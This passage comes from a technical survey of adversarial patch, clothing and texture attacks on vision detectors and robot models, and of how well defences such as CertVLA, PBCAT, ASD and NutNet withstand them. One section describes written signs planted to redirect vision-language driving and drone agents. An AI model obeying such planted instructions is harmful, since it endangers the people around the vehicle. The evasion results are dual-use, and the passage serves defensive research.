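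Unlike PatchCleanser's certificate, this one is available while the system is in use, even if the patch would have fooled the undefended model. But the movement it uses for comparison comes from an image with two regions blanked out, and the model may plan badly from it. To infer from the certificate that the task will succeed, one must also assume that the robot completes the task whenever all its movements stay within the calibrated regions. No finite number of trials can establish this for a real robot.

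The checks also require a lot of computation. With a grid of 8×8 masks, which Lu and colleagues used in one experiment, a decision takes at least 65 runs of the model on masked images and could take 4,160.

### Defended and certified success

Defended success is the share of attacked episodes in which the robot completes the task with CertVLA running. Certified success counts only those in which every decision also passes the test. Lu and colleagues tested four VLA models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks such as moving objects to a named place. Some attacks used patches, and others changed the surface texture of an object. The table gives success rates in percent, averaged over four groups of tasks.

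| Model | Patch, defended | Patch, certified | Texture, defended | Texture, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, retrained on masked images | 94.0 | 82.5 | 70.3 | 56.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 94.0 | 94.0 | 78.0 | 76.8 |
| π0 | 83.5 | 61.8 | 84.0 | 62.5 |
| π0.5 | 90.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 | 88.5 |

Some results differ greatly from the averages. On tasks involving spatial relations, π0 completed 82% of episodes under the patch attack, but only 36% were both successful and certified. The two OpenVLA models completed 40% or fewer of the long tasks under the texture attack. Lu and colleagues don't list success rates without CertVLA beside these results, so readers can't tell from them how much the defence helped.

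Certified success is a weaker measure than a classifier's certified accuracy, because it isn't a lower limit that holds for every attack. CertVLA issues its certificates during attacked episodes, so a different patch could make more decisions fail the test and lower certified success.

In the real-robot test, an arm controlled by π0.5 had to pick up and place an object. It succeeded in nine of ten trials without a patch and four of ten with one. With CertVLA, it succeeded in six of ten trials with a patch, and three of those successes were certified. The improvement of two trials could easily be due to chance.

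### What the calibration assumes

Lu and colleagues set τ using clean episodes that they had not used to calculate Q. Each episode gets a score S, the smallest τ at which all its decisions would pass. They sort the n scores and choose

τ = the k-th smallest score, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉.

This guarantees that a new clean episode passes with probability at least 1 − α. The main results use α = 0.5, so the guarantee allows up to half of clean episodes to go without a certificate. With 19 calibration episodes, this α makes τ the tenth smallest score. Reducing α to 0.05 would make τ the largest of the 19 scores. More episodes would pass, but each certificate would permit larger deviations.

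The guarantee assumes that the calibration episodes and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to have come in any order. A new object, different lighting or a moved camera can break this assumption. Even when it holds, the probability is an average over episodes, so one difficult task could fail almost every time.

The method itself also makes exchangeability doubtful. CertVLA uses τ to choose the robot's movements, but τ isn't known until calibration is finished. The calibration episodes therefore can't come from exactly the system that later runs, and that system may move the robot into different positions.

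The simulation results suggest that the mismatch matters. If the episodes are exchangeable and no scores are tied, the new score is equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks, so it passes with probability k / (n + 1). This is about 50% for α = 0.5 and a reasonably large n. An attack should make passing harder, yet at least 94% of OpenVLA-OFT's episodes passed under the patch attack. The calibration set may have been very small, or the test episodes may have differed from it in a way that made them easier to certify.

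The proof that a certified movement is close to one free of the patch's influence doesn't depend on exchangeability, but it requires the patch to fit inside a mask in both camera views. One camera is on the robot's wrist, so as the arm reaches towards an object with a patch beside it, the patch takes up more of that camera's image. The patch may outgrow the masks, and CertVLA could then keep issuing certificates that are no longer valid.

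## Attacks outside the single-patch assumption: clothing, textures and written signs

An attacker can wear a shirt and trousers printed all over with an adversarial pattern. The pattern then covers most of what the camera sees of that person, so a defence that removes the pattern also removes the person. Paint or a printed wrap over a whole car causes the same problem.

Clothing also defeats most of the guarantees. In a 224×224 image, a garment 100 pixels wide touches more than half of the 19-pixel vertical bands used for voting, so no lead in the vote is large enough to guarantee the result. PatchCleanser could use masks big enough to cover the garment, but they would hide the person too. Texture scores and trained patch detectors have no such fixed limit, so their performance on clothing has to be tested experimentally.

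### One set of clothes against nine defences

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, first tested the effect of patch size alone. They used feature norm clipping (FNC), a defence that limits the strength of a detector's internal activations and makes no assumption about patch size. With a patch of the usual width, a fifth of the diagonal of the person's box, FNC kept Faster R-CNN's AP for people at 53 or more, even when they designed the patch to defeat it. The undefended detector scored 37.3. When they made the patch 1.5 times as wide, FNC no longer made a significant difference.

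They then designed patterns for whole outfits, using a 3D model of a person rendered in front of photographs. They tested nine defences, four of which appeared in earlier sections: local gradient smoothing (LGS), Jedi, SAC and NAPGuard. Of the others, IDBD looks for high entropy and sharp edges, FNC and APE limit unusual activations, and UDF surrounds the image with a trained border. The ninth is a detector adversarially trained on images with faint noise over every pixel.

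In the rendered images, random patterns did little harm to the undefended Faster R-CNN, which scored an AP of 88.5. The adversarial pattern reduced its AP to 0.03, and none of the nine defences raised it above 6. A pattern designed against the undefended detector was enough to defeat seven of them, while FNC and the adversarially trained detector required attacks designed specifically against them. SAC also did badly on random patterns, with an AP of 48.5, presumably because it masked harmless clothing.

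For the physical test, the researchers designed one pattern against three models at once: the undefended detector, the one with FNC and the adversarially trained one. They had the pattern printed and tailored into a shirt and trousers, and filmed two people turning around in the outfit. An attack succeeded in a frame if the detector drew no sufficiently accurate "person" box with confidence above 0.5. The table gives success rates in percent for this outfit and for one designed against the undefended detector alone.

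| Defence | Outfit designed against the undefended detector | Outfit designed against three models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial training on faint noise | 5.5 | 64.8 |
| IDBD | 25.0 | 69.5 |
| UDF | 72.7 | 81.3 |
| LGS | 28.1 | 82.8 |
| Jedi | 78.9 | 87.5 |
| APE | 92.2 | 94.5 |
| SAC | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| NAPGuard | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| FNC | 95.3 | 98.4 |

SAC and NAPGuard, the two trained patch detectors, did not change the success rate of any outfit in the study, which suggests that they seldom recognised the clothing as a patch. Adversarial training, LGS and IDBD worked well against the outfit designed for the undefended detector but much less well against the other outfit. The attackers had not designed that other outfit to beat LGS, IDBD or five of the other defences, so an attack aimed at any of these might succeed even more often.

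The defences worked best on side views of the person, where less of the pattern is visible. From the front, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time against every defence. All the percentages are multiples of 1/128, so they probably come from 128 frames, and differences of a few points mean little.

### AdvTiles: camouflage that works from most angles

The outfits in that study didn't have to look ordinary. Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), in *AdvTiles*, designed clothing that looks like camouflage. They build the pattern from small interchangeable pieces and optimise both the pieces and their arrangement. (These tiles are parts of the cloth, not the image tiles that a defence processes.)

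In rendered scenes with sun, rain, dusk and darkness, the clothing hid people from the detector YOLOv5 in 97.5% of cases, compared with 12.8% for random camouflage and 73.6% for AdvCaT, an earlier adversarial camouflage. AdvTiles averaged 86.2% across several detectors. A pattern designed against YOLOv8 succeeded 75.8% of the time against YOLOv5 and 97.2% against FCOS, so the attacker doesn't always need access to the detector in use.

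Much of the advantage of clothing comes from the area it covers. AdvPatch, an early patch for hiding people, succeeded in 12.6% of cases as a single patch and 62.1% when repeated over the whole outfit.

The attack's success rate fell with distance, from 95.9% at 3 metres to 60.8% at 9 metres. Random camouflage already reached 32.2% at 9 metres, so some of the misses at that distance were not caused by the adversarial pattern. With real clothing, Wang and colleagues report success rates above 90% at most viewing angles. They did not test AdvTiles against any defence.

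### Training on the worst rectangle

Adversarial training doesn't need to find or remove the altered area, so in principle it can apply to clothing. Models have usually been trained on images with faint noise across the whole image. *Defending against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) found that this gave limited protection against two well-known physical attacks: patterned eyeglass frames that fool face recognition, and stickers on stop signs.

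They proposed training on rectangles instead. If f is the classifier with weights θ, r the position of a rectangle and δ its content, the training looks for

min over θ of E[ max over r and δ of L( f(x with δ at r), y ) ],

where L is the classifier's error on an image x with true label y. Optimising the content at every possible position would take too long. The method therefore slides a plain grey rectangle over the image to find where it does most harm, and optimises the content only there. A faster version tries only a few positions where the gradient is large. The classifier then trains on the resulting image, and the process repeats.

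On stop signs with simulated stickers, the rectangle-trained classifier kept more than 90% accuracy under strong attacks. The best classifier trained on faint noise scored below 50%, and randomized smoothing, which votes over many noisy copies of the image, scored slightly above 60%. The rectangle-trained face classifier also withstood the eyeglass attack much better than these methods, although eyeglass frames aren't rectangular. It remained robust to patches covering 20% of the image.

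Wu and colleagues pasted all the attacks into the images digitally, and their tasks were small, with ten faces and 16 kinds of sign. They tested only classifiers and did not test clothing.

### Why a stored collection of patches is not enough

A developer could avoid repeating the search by making patches once and training on them. Incremental patch generation, introduced in *IPG* (Lee, Na and colleagues, 2025), is a faster way to build such a collection. It keeps updating one patch on successive random samples of images and saves a copy after each sample. It produced 25 patches in 112.6 hours, whereas the usual method took 49.4 hours for one. Its patches were slightly weaker than the usual method's but more varied in their effect on the detector's internal features.

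Lee and colleagues trained a YOLOv5 detector on a mixture of clean images and images containing 50 of these patches. The success rate of those same patches fell from 62.1% to 16.2%, but newly designed patches still succeeded 58.8% of the time against the trained detector. This drop of 3.3 percentage points suggests that the detector mostly learned to handle the patches it was trained on, although Lee and colleagues present it as a significant gain in robustness.

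In Vax-a-Net, as Lee and colleagues describe it, a generative network produces effective patches while the classifier trains to resist them. Unlike a fixed collection, these patches can change as the classifier improves. Vax-a-Net was the first defence of this kind, but it applies only to image classification.

### PBCAT: patches combined with faint noise

Object detection makes the search for the worst patch more expensive, because one image may contain many objects. By the estimate in *PBCAT*, the cost of the rectangle method would grow in proportion to the number of objects. PBCAT takes a cheaper route:

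1. For each object, with a probability of 50%, it chooses a square at a random place inside the object's box. The square's side is about 28% of the box's diagonal. A fixed place would let the detector work out the box from the position of the patch.
2. It divides the square into 64 blocks and keeps the half where changing the pixels would affect the detector's error most.
3. It changes the pixels in these blocks by up to 64/255 of the full brightness range, and all the pixels in the image by up to 4/255. Both changes go in the direction that increases the error.
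4. It adjusts the detector to reduce the error, using the same pass through the network to work out the next changes to the image.

The total change to the image is δ = δₚ ⊙ M + δ_g, where δₚ is the patch, M marks the blocks that PBCAT kept, and δ_g is the faint noise. Training Faster R-CNN this way took 44 hours on eight graphics cards, compared with 34 hours using the faint noise alone.

The noise is used in training mainly because of adversarial clothing. It is faint enough to cover the whole person without hiding anything, whereas large, unrestricted patterns can hide the whole object and leave the detector nothing to learn from. In one comparison, doubling the width of the training patches lowered AP against an adversarial clothing pattern from 50.8 to 24.6.

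Tests of the separate parts support this explanation. Detectors trained only on square patches scored below 2 against adversarial clothing. Adding noise raised the scores to 19–25, and choosing the most sensitive blocks raised them to 56–63.

### Separating patterns by scale

Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Patch-Based and Texture-Based Adversarial Attacks with Spectral Decomposition*, combined a texture score with adversarial training. Their defence, adversarial spectrum defense (ASD), measures how strongly an image varies at several scales. It starts with each 2×2 block of a greyscale image. If the top row of the block contains the values a and b and the bottom row c and d, ASD computes

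D₁ = ½(b + d − a − c), D₂ = ½(c + d − a − b), D₃ = ½(a + d − b − c),

which measure left-to-right, top-to-bottom and diagonal differences. It combines them into F = √(D₁² + D₂² + D₃²). It also computes ½(a + b + c + d) for each block, which gives an image half as wide and half as high, and repeats the process on that image to measure coarser variation.

Fine and coarse patterns show up at different scales. For example, black and white vertical stripes can have pixel values 0 and 1. If each stripe is one pixel wide, a block has a = c = 0 and b = d = 1, so F = 1 at the finest scale. If the stripes are two pixels wide and line up with the blocks, every block has a single colour and F = 0 at that scale. At the next scale, the neighbouring values are 0 and 2, so F = 2.

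ASD smooths F and flags areas above a threshold of 0.17 at the finest scale, doubling the threshold at each coarser one. It blurs everything flagged at any scale. Coarse scales can pick up the outline of a small or distant person, so the detector processes four versions of the image, one unfiltered and three filtered using one, two and three scales. ASD then merges the resulting boxes. The whole process takes 56.8 milliseconds per image on one graphics card, compared with 22.5 for the detector alone.

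An attacker can keep a pattern's contrast below ASD's threshold. Such a pattern lowered the AP of a standard detector with ASD to 58.8, compared with about 72 under two other adaptive attacks. Zhang, Chang and colleagues therefore pair ASD with a detector trained on faint noise. They reason that a pattern too weak for ASD to flag should be the kind of small change the detector has learned to resist.

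The proof shows only the converse, that if every pixel changes by at most ε, F at scale i changes by at most 2ⁱε. A large change can also produce small differences. Repainting a white shirt uniform black changes every pixel completely, but F stays at zero inside the shirt. A smoothly shaded pattern may likewise escape ASD without being faint, so the two parts together are not guaranteed to cover every attack.

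### Results against patches and clothing

The table compares the defences on Faster R-CNN under adaptive attacks, using AP@0.5 for people. AdvTexture repeats an unrestricted pattern over the clothing, and AdvCaT limits the pattern to camouflage colours and shapes. The last two rows come from Zhang, Chang and colleagues, and the other rows come from *PBCAT*. The two sources report almost the same figures for the undefended detector.

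| Defence | Clean photographs | AdvPatch | AdvTexture clothing | AdvCaT clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| SAC | 96.2 | 57.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Jedi | 92.3 | 64.4 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Training on faint noise | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |
| ASD | 96.3 | 58.8 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| ASD with training on faint noise | 96.1 | 88.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

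SAC and Jedi help against patches but hardly at all against clothing. ASD alone also does badly against clothing, so adversarial training appears to be essential. ASD can run in front of any detector, but nobody has reported results for ASD combined with PBCAT.

The results depend on the detector. With DN-DETR, a transformer-based detector, PBCAT scored 56.8 against AdvCaT but only 16.8 against AdvTexture. With FCOS, ASD and noise training together scored 66.6 against AdvTexture but 31.8 against AdvCaT.

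Neither defence has been tested against the strongest clothing attack, either. That attack, from the study of nine defences, used patterns that didn't have to repeat or resemble camouflage, and it reduced the noise-trained Faster R-CNN to an AP of 6.0. AdvTexture and AdvCaT left the same kind of detector with APs of 30.5 and 39.6. Scores of 55 to 70 against these two weaker attacks may therefore overstate how well PBCAT and ASD would withstand an attacker who doesn't care how the clothes look.

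In videos of people wearing real adversarial clothes, the noise-trained detector scored 99.0 on AdvTexture and 100 on AdvCaT, and adding ASD raised the AdvTexture score to 100. The clothes' designers had targeted an undefended detector, so this was a much easier test. LGS, for example, scored 98.8 on the AdvCaT clothes, but only 0.4 on the AdvTexture ones. PBCAT reports that its detector found people in most frames of similar videos, but gives no rate.

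### Signs that give instructions

Some vehicles and drones use a vision-language model, which takes images and text together and can answer in words. Such a model can read a sign and may treat its words as an instruction. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) placed misleading written instructions in view of four systems: agents for emergency drone landing, autonomous driving and aerial object tracking, and a real robotic vehicle. The attack consistently outperformed the existing attacks they compared it with. They conclude that these systems need defences beyond those developed for ordinary adversarial examples.

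A sign like this doesn't need unusual pixels. Its lettering has sharp edges, as does the lettering on a genuine sign, and ASD's blurring could make both unreadable. Strong activations don't help identify it either, because the model is supposed to respond to text. A trained detector could find writing in the image, but it would still have to distinguish the writing the vehicle should obey from the rest.

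Masking and voting don't depend on what a patch looks like, so their proofs can cover printed words if the sign is small enough and the model chooses from a fixed list of answers. If the model outputs free movements instead, a method like CertVLA would be needed. However, these guarantees require the answer to stay the same when any small region changes. A car that obeys a "road closed" sign must change its answer because of one small region, so it can't also have a guarantee for that decision.

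Adversarial training may be more suitable. A developer could train the model on misleading signs paired with the correct action, and on genuine signs paired with the action they call for. The developer would need a clear rule for telling the two apart, such as ignoring any text that isn't on an official road sign, though an attacker could still imitate an official sign.

### Repeating patterns and stereo depth

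A stereo camera estimates distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the distance between the cameras and d the number of pixels by which the point shifts between the images, its distance is

Z = fB / d.

With f = 800 and B = 0.5 metres, an object 10 metres away shifts by 40 pixels. If it carries identical stripes that repeat every 20 pixels, a stripe in one image matches the correct stripe in the other and that stripe's neighbours equally well. A shift of 20 pixels would put the object 20 metres away, and a shift of 60 pixels 6.7 metres away. The stripes are photographed accurately, but they don't contain enough information to choose between these distances.

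*DepthVanish* (2025) reports that repeating an optimised texture without gaps worked poorly once printed, and that leaving regular gaps between the repeats made the attack much more effective. The resulting striped patches misled two trained stereo networks, RAFT-Stereo and STTR, and a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense.

The pattern can also cover a whole object. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes textures designed to look consistent from both cameras. Textures without this consistency had little effect on the estimated depth. In a simulated scene, a human figure covered in a consistent texture blended into the background of the depth map. The paper also reports a test of the attack on Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system.

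Classical stereo algorithms compute a matching score for each possible shift, so a simple software check can reject an estimate when the second-best match is almost as good as the best and lies at a clearly different shift. The vehicle then has no distance estimate instead of a wrong one, and still needs another way to measure the distance. Fences and railings can also trigger this check. A trained network may return only a finished depth map, without the scores that the check needs.

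The image defences are poorly suited to this problem. A texture score might flag the stripes, but blurring or masking them removes the detail needed to match the two cameras' images. Training a network on repeating patterns with the correct depth might teach it to rely on the object's outline or the ground beneath it. However, training cannot recover a distance from stripes alone when several distances would produce the same two images.

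## The same defences against the same attacks

Most of the results so far come from the developers of each defence, who chose their own patches, detectors and scores. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) instead tested eleven defences, all developed by other researchers, on one set of attacked images, the Adversarial Patch Defense Evaluation (APDE) dataset. It tested only the detection of people.

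### Building the APDE dataset

The researchers made 94 patches using 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors, and placed each patch in 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO, for a total of 94,000 images. APRICOT has 1,011 images, and GAP, the dataset used to train NAPGuard, has 9,266. In the hiding attacks, every person in the picture carries a patch.

The attacks are less varied than these numbers suggest. Eight of the methods account for 88 of the patches, with one patch per method for each detector. Five of those eight methods are variants of two attacks, T-SEA and AdvTexture. The patches also target only the detectors, not the defences.

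*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* altered some of the defences so that all of them erase the patch. In the altered versions, Ad-YOLO covers whatever it labels as a patch, and local gradient smoothing (LGS) fills the areas it flags instead of damping them. The published code for DIFFender was incomplete, so the researchers rebuilt the missing parts from the DIFFender paper.

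### Scores against hiding attacks

The table gives AP@0.5 for people, averaged over the 11 detectors. "Lowest" is the worst score for any combination of detector and attack in the main comparison.

| Defence | No patch | Mean under attack | Lowest | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | – | – |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 | 0.07 s |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 | about 30 s |
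| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 | 0.46 s |
| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 | 0.83 s |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 | 0.06 s |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 | 0.04 s |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 | 3.4 s |
| Z-Mask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 | 0.42 s |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 | 12.2 s |

NutNet, PAD and NAPGuard perform almost equally well on average, but NutNet has the best worst-case performance and is much faster than the other two. PAD is far too slow for video. *AntiStyler* reports similar speed differences on other hardware, with 55 seconds per image for PAD, 7.6 for DIFFender and 0.05 for NutNet.

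The undefended average of 30.74 is probably too low to compare with the other averages. Elsewhere the researchers list undefended scores for five of the eight main attacks, which average 51.9. If both sets of results cover the same detectors, the average over all eight attacks would be at least 32.4, even if the other three attacks had reduced AP to zero. The defended averages are close in the two sets, so 30.74 may reflect only the strongest attack on each detector. In that case, NutNet's average gain is about 25 points rather than 46.

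The lowest scores in the table also leave out two attacks designed for clothing, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt. SAC scored 4.17 against AdvCloak and Ad-YOLO scored 8.19 against AdvTshirt, both well below the lowest scores the table lists for these defences.

The researchers tested appearing attacks with a single patch that YOLOv2 mistakes for a person. Here a high AP for people means the attack worked. YOLOv2's AP was 35.4 without a defence, 18.2 with SAC, 1.0 with NAPGuard and 0 with either PAD or NutNet. Ad-YOLO made almost no difference, at 35.1, because it labelled the patch as a person too.

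### Other comparisons give a different ranking

Two later papers compared many of the same defences. *False Positives Matter* (Jing, Wang and colleagues) tested them against 11 patches on INRIA images of people. *AntiStyler* used three attacks on many kinds of object in COCO images. The table shows average scores under attack with the Faster R-CNN detector. The columns use different scales, so only the order of the defences within each column can be compared.

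| Defence | APDE | Jing and colleagues | *AntiStyler* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4 | 69.5 | 20.6 |
| NAPGuard | 85.8 | – | 31.7 |
| NutNet | 84.0 | 69.2 | 28.0 |
| LGS | 80.6 | 73.9 | 28.4 |
| PAD | 80.1 | 87.0 | 33.0 |
| DIFFender | 68.9 | – | 23.7 |
| Jedi | 68.1 | 70.9 | – |
| SAC | 65.8 | 74.3 | 29.9 |

NutNet ranks near the top on APDE but made no overall difference in the tests by Jing and colleagues. With the transformer-based detector DETR, it lowered the score on 10 of the 11 patches, probably because it also erases some harmless parts of the image. When the attack is weak, this can harm detection more than removing the patch helps. In the *AntiStyler* tests, NutNet lowered the average score on clean images from 48.9 to 40.2. The same problem may be present on APDE, where YOLOv7, the detector that resisted the patches best, scored slightly lower with NutNet (63.7) than without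 it (65.1).

PAD did well in all three comparisons, but Jing also led its development. Both later papers rank their own new defence first. *AntiStyler*'s developers tuned it separately for each dataset but ran the other defences with published code and weights.

### Finding the patch and restoring the detection

APDE includes the true outline of every patch, so the researchers could measure how accurately each defence finds it. For image n, let TPₙ be the number of patch pixels that the defence marks, FPₙ the number of other pixels it marks, and FNₙ the number of patch pixels it misses. They used two averages:

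SmIoU = Σ TPₙ / Σ (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ),

NmIoU = (1/N) Σ [ TPₙ / (TPₙ + FPₙ + FNₙ) ].

SmIoU adds up the pixels across all images before dividing, so large patches count for more, while NmIoU gives every image equal weight. Suppose a defence marks 9,000 pixels of a 10,000-pixel patch in one image and 100 pixels of a 1,000-pixel patch in another, with no false positives. NmIoU is then 0.50, but SmIoU is 0.83.

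NAPGuard finds patches most accurately, but NutNet restores detection best. The difference is clearest for DM-NAP, an attack that uses a picture of a Pomeranian. Against it, NAPGuard had an SmIoU of 35% and raised the detector's AP by 2.8 points, while NutNet had an SmIoU of 13% and raised AP by 10.1 points. A low SmIoU can come from false positives on the background, which do little harm if no person is there.

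The researchers conclude that defences should be judged by the AP of the attacked object. As support, they show that AP agrees well with the attack success rate, but this is unsurprising because both measure the same detector's output. AP for people also ignores damage to the rest of the image. Jing and colleagues show examples in which existing defences erase faces and shop windows while the detector still finds the pedestrians. They propose also reporting the share of erased pixels that lie outside any patch, which would matter to a system that uses the image for other purposes too.

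When the researchers increased the patch size, the defences marked the patches more accurately, but the AP for people fell. A larger patch lets the attacker control more pixels and also hides more of the person, which masking the patch cannot restore. SAC, Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and NutNet had a higher SmIoU than NmIoU, so they did better on large patches. PAD showed the opposite pattern because it often marked large areas of background.

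How the defences replaced the patch mattered less. Black filling worked better than grey, and repainting helped some defences and hurt others, but the differences were small.

### Why some defences miss naturalistic patches

The table below shows the AP without a defence and how much each defence changed it. T-SEA, TC-EGA (a version of AdvTexture) and AdvPatch produce noisy or abstract patterns. GNAP and DM-NAP produce pictures of dogs.

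| Attack | No defence | SAC | Ad-YOLO | NAPGuard | DIFFender | PAD | NutNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.6 | +12.2 | +19.7 | +42.6 | +11.0 | +37.0 | +31.5 |
| TC-EGA | 44.4 | +14.3 | +19.9 | +23.8 | +15.6 | +28.4 | +35.8 |
| AdvPatch | 33.9 | +18.5 | +23.5 | +40.5 | +17.7 | +34.5 | +38.4 |
| GNAP | 73.5 | 0.0 | +2.0 | +7.8 | −6.0 | +9.7 | +7.0 |
| DM-NAP | 71.2 | +0.2 | +0.9 | +2.8 | +0.9 | +13.4 | +10.1 |

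The difference is partly because the dog patches do less harm, so there is less to restore. If the clean score is about 92.7, PAD recovers between half and two-thirds of the loss in every row. SAC recovers 22% to 31% of the loss from the noisy patches but almost none of the loss from the dog patches, so it does miss them.

Earlier work attributed the difficulty of finding naturalistic patches to their high frequencies, the fine detail in which neighbouring pixels differ sharply, because this detail resembles the surroundings. But the APDE paper found little difference between the frequencies in the two kinds of patch. It argues instead that naturalistic patches come from a different data distribution, meaning that their overall visual features differ from those of the patches that defences usually train on.

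They measured this with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares two sets of images using features from a trained network:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ ).

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average features of the two sets, Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe how the features vary, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. A low value means the sets are similar. For patches made against Faster R-CNN, the three noisy attacks were 57 to 75 apart from each other, while the dog patches were 149 to 173 away from them.

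The best evidence for this explanation is an exception, the TC-EGA patch made against YOLOv2. It isn't naturalistic, but its FIDs from the other two noisy patches were 142 and 163. With NAPGuard, YOLOv2 scored 47.5 against TC-EGA, compared with 72.9 against T-SEA and 68.4 against AdvPatch. An unfamiliar patch can therefore evade a trained defence even if it doesn't look natural. The exact distances may be unreliable, because FID is designed for large collections of images and the researchers don't explain how they applied it to individual patches.

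If unfamiliarity is the problem, training on more varied patches should help. Retraining SAC, Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard on APDE raised their AP by an average of 15.09 points in tests on seven attacks. Much of this came from SAC's improvement on AdvCloak, from 4.2 to 71.3, and the median gain was 8 points.

The training set contained no AdvCloak or AdvTshirt patches, so those results show that the benefit extends to some new attacks, but Ad-YOLO reached only 22.4 against AdvCloak and 37.5 against AdvTshirt. For the other five attacks, the same patches probably appeared in both training and testing. The training set has 56,400 images, which isn't a multiple of 1,000, so the split can't have kept all 1,000 images of every patch together.

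More data didn't always help. Retraining NAPGuard on APRICOT lowered its score against AdvCloak from 52.2 to 43.9. Retraining SAC on GAP, which has only 25 patches, raised its score to 63.2 and gave it most of the improvement it got with APDE.

### Printed patches

The researchers also printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with a phone at distances of 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five light levels and from angles between −90° and 90°. The attacks weakened with distance, as AP rose from about 60 to 85. Brighter light also weakened the attacks and helped the defences. The defences did worst when the camera was within 30° of head-on, where AP was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Each patch has only 18 frames, too few to cover every combination of distance, light and angle, so the apparent effect of one factor may be partly due to another.

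Defences that did well on digital images generally did well here too. LGS and NAPGuard, for example, removed patches effectively. PAD was the main exception and fell behind many other defences. It found the patches but often misclassified the person as a patch too and removed both, so the detector could not find the person.

One possible reason is that PAD's compression test finds less evidence of a patch when a camera has photographed the patch and its wearer together.

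*AntiStyler* reports that the other defences in its comparison did not improve detection under attack when tested on Superstore, a dataset of real photographs with printed patches.

### Attacks designed against each defence

The main scores come from patches made without accounting for the defence, so the researchers also ran adaptive attacks. For SAC, Z-Mask, Jedi, DIFFender and NutNet, they repeated the attacks from the defences' own papers. For Ad-YOLO and NAPGuard, they added the defence's output to the attacker's objective, and for LGS they rewarded smooth patches.

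SAC and LGS were easy to bypass, while PAD, DIFFender, Z-Mask and Jedi held up better. The researchers conclude that a defence is relatively robust if it is complex or random, or if it relies on a property that all effective patches share.

PAD and DIFFender may have held up only because the attacks were weak. The researchers assumed they couldn't compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model, so they made the patch resemble its surroundings and didn't use PAD's output to guide the search. They attribute DIFFender's resistance to its randomness, which makes an attack harder to optimise. Attackers can often overcome both missing gradients and randomness with the techniques of Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described earlier.

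PAD's slowness also protects it in a test like this, because at 30 seconds per image, a search that ran PAD 1,000 times would take more than eight hours for one photograph. A determined attacker could still run such a search, especially with several computers.

The argument that Z-Mask and Jedi resist adaptive attacks is stronger, because a patch that avoids strong activations or high entropy tends to do less harm. But their average scores against ordinary patches were only 56.7 and 58.9, so an attacker has little need to adapt.

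The result for SAC conflicts with its original evaluation, in which an informed attack lowered its COCO score by only one point more than an ordinary attack did. The APDE researchers repeated that attack and found SAC easy to bypass. They used universal patches on people, while SAC's developers tested 100×100 patches on many kinds of object, so a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

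### Certified defences under a single attack

The researchers compared the certified defences DetectorGuard and ObjectSeeker with the empirical ones using only T-SEA patches. With one patch and the detector YOLOv3, AP was 32.2 without a defence, 69.2 with ObjectSeeker, 86.6 with PAD and 87.4 with NutNet. With two patches, AP was 68.9 with ObjectSeeker, 80.2 with PAD and 84.0 with NutNet. With three patches, AP was 82.1 with NutNet, but the researchers didn't test the certified defences. They note that ObjectSeeker's computation grows very quickly with the number of patches.

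ObjectSeeker performs worse than the best empirical defences against this familiar attack, but these scores don't measure what its certificates provide. No attack within the threat model can remove an object that ObjectSeeker has certified, while a better attack might reduce NutNet's score to almost nothing. However, ObjectSeeker could certify only 18% of Pascal VOC objects when the attacker could put the patch anywhere.

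DetectorGuard's score of 68.5 is harder to interpret because DetectorGuard never adds a missing box, so it can't raise AP in the usual sense. The researchers may have counted alarms as successes, but they don't explain this.

### Clothing and other objects

APDE measures only the detection of people, so it can't show which defence would work best for cars, road signs or most other objects. It also contains no full outfits. The researchers list patterns printed on clothes and cars as future work.

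*PBCAT* describes patches as "the simplest form" of physical attack, and the results for AdvTexture differ greatly depending on whether it is used as a patch or on clothing. In the APDE tests, which used the TC-EGA version of AdvTexture as a patch, detectors with SAC had an average AP of 58.8. In *PBCAT*'s tests, where the pattern covered a person's clothes, Faster R-CNN with SAC scored 0.3.

### REAP: realistic patches on road signs

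Taking real photographs is slow, while pasting patches into images ignores how they would look in the scene. As a compromise, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, annotated 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs so that a program can draw any patch on a sign with the correct angle and lighting.

To get the angle right, the program matches four points on the sign to the same points on a flat, front-facing version. (Triangular signs use three.) It then adjusts the patch P for the light:

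P_relit = αP + β,

where β is the sign's 20th-percentile pixel value and α is the difference between its 80th and 20th percentiles. If these percentiles are 0.6 and 0.1, then α = 0.5 and β = 0.1. Pure white in the patch becomes 0.6 and pure black becomes 0.1, which halves the contrast. Hingun and colleagues checked the method against 44 pairs of photographs of real signs with and without a patch.

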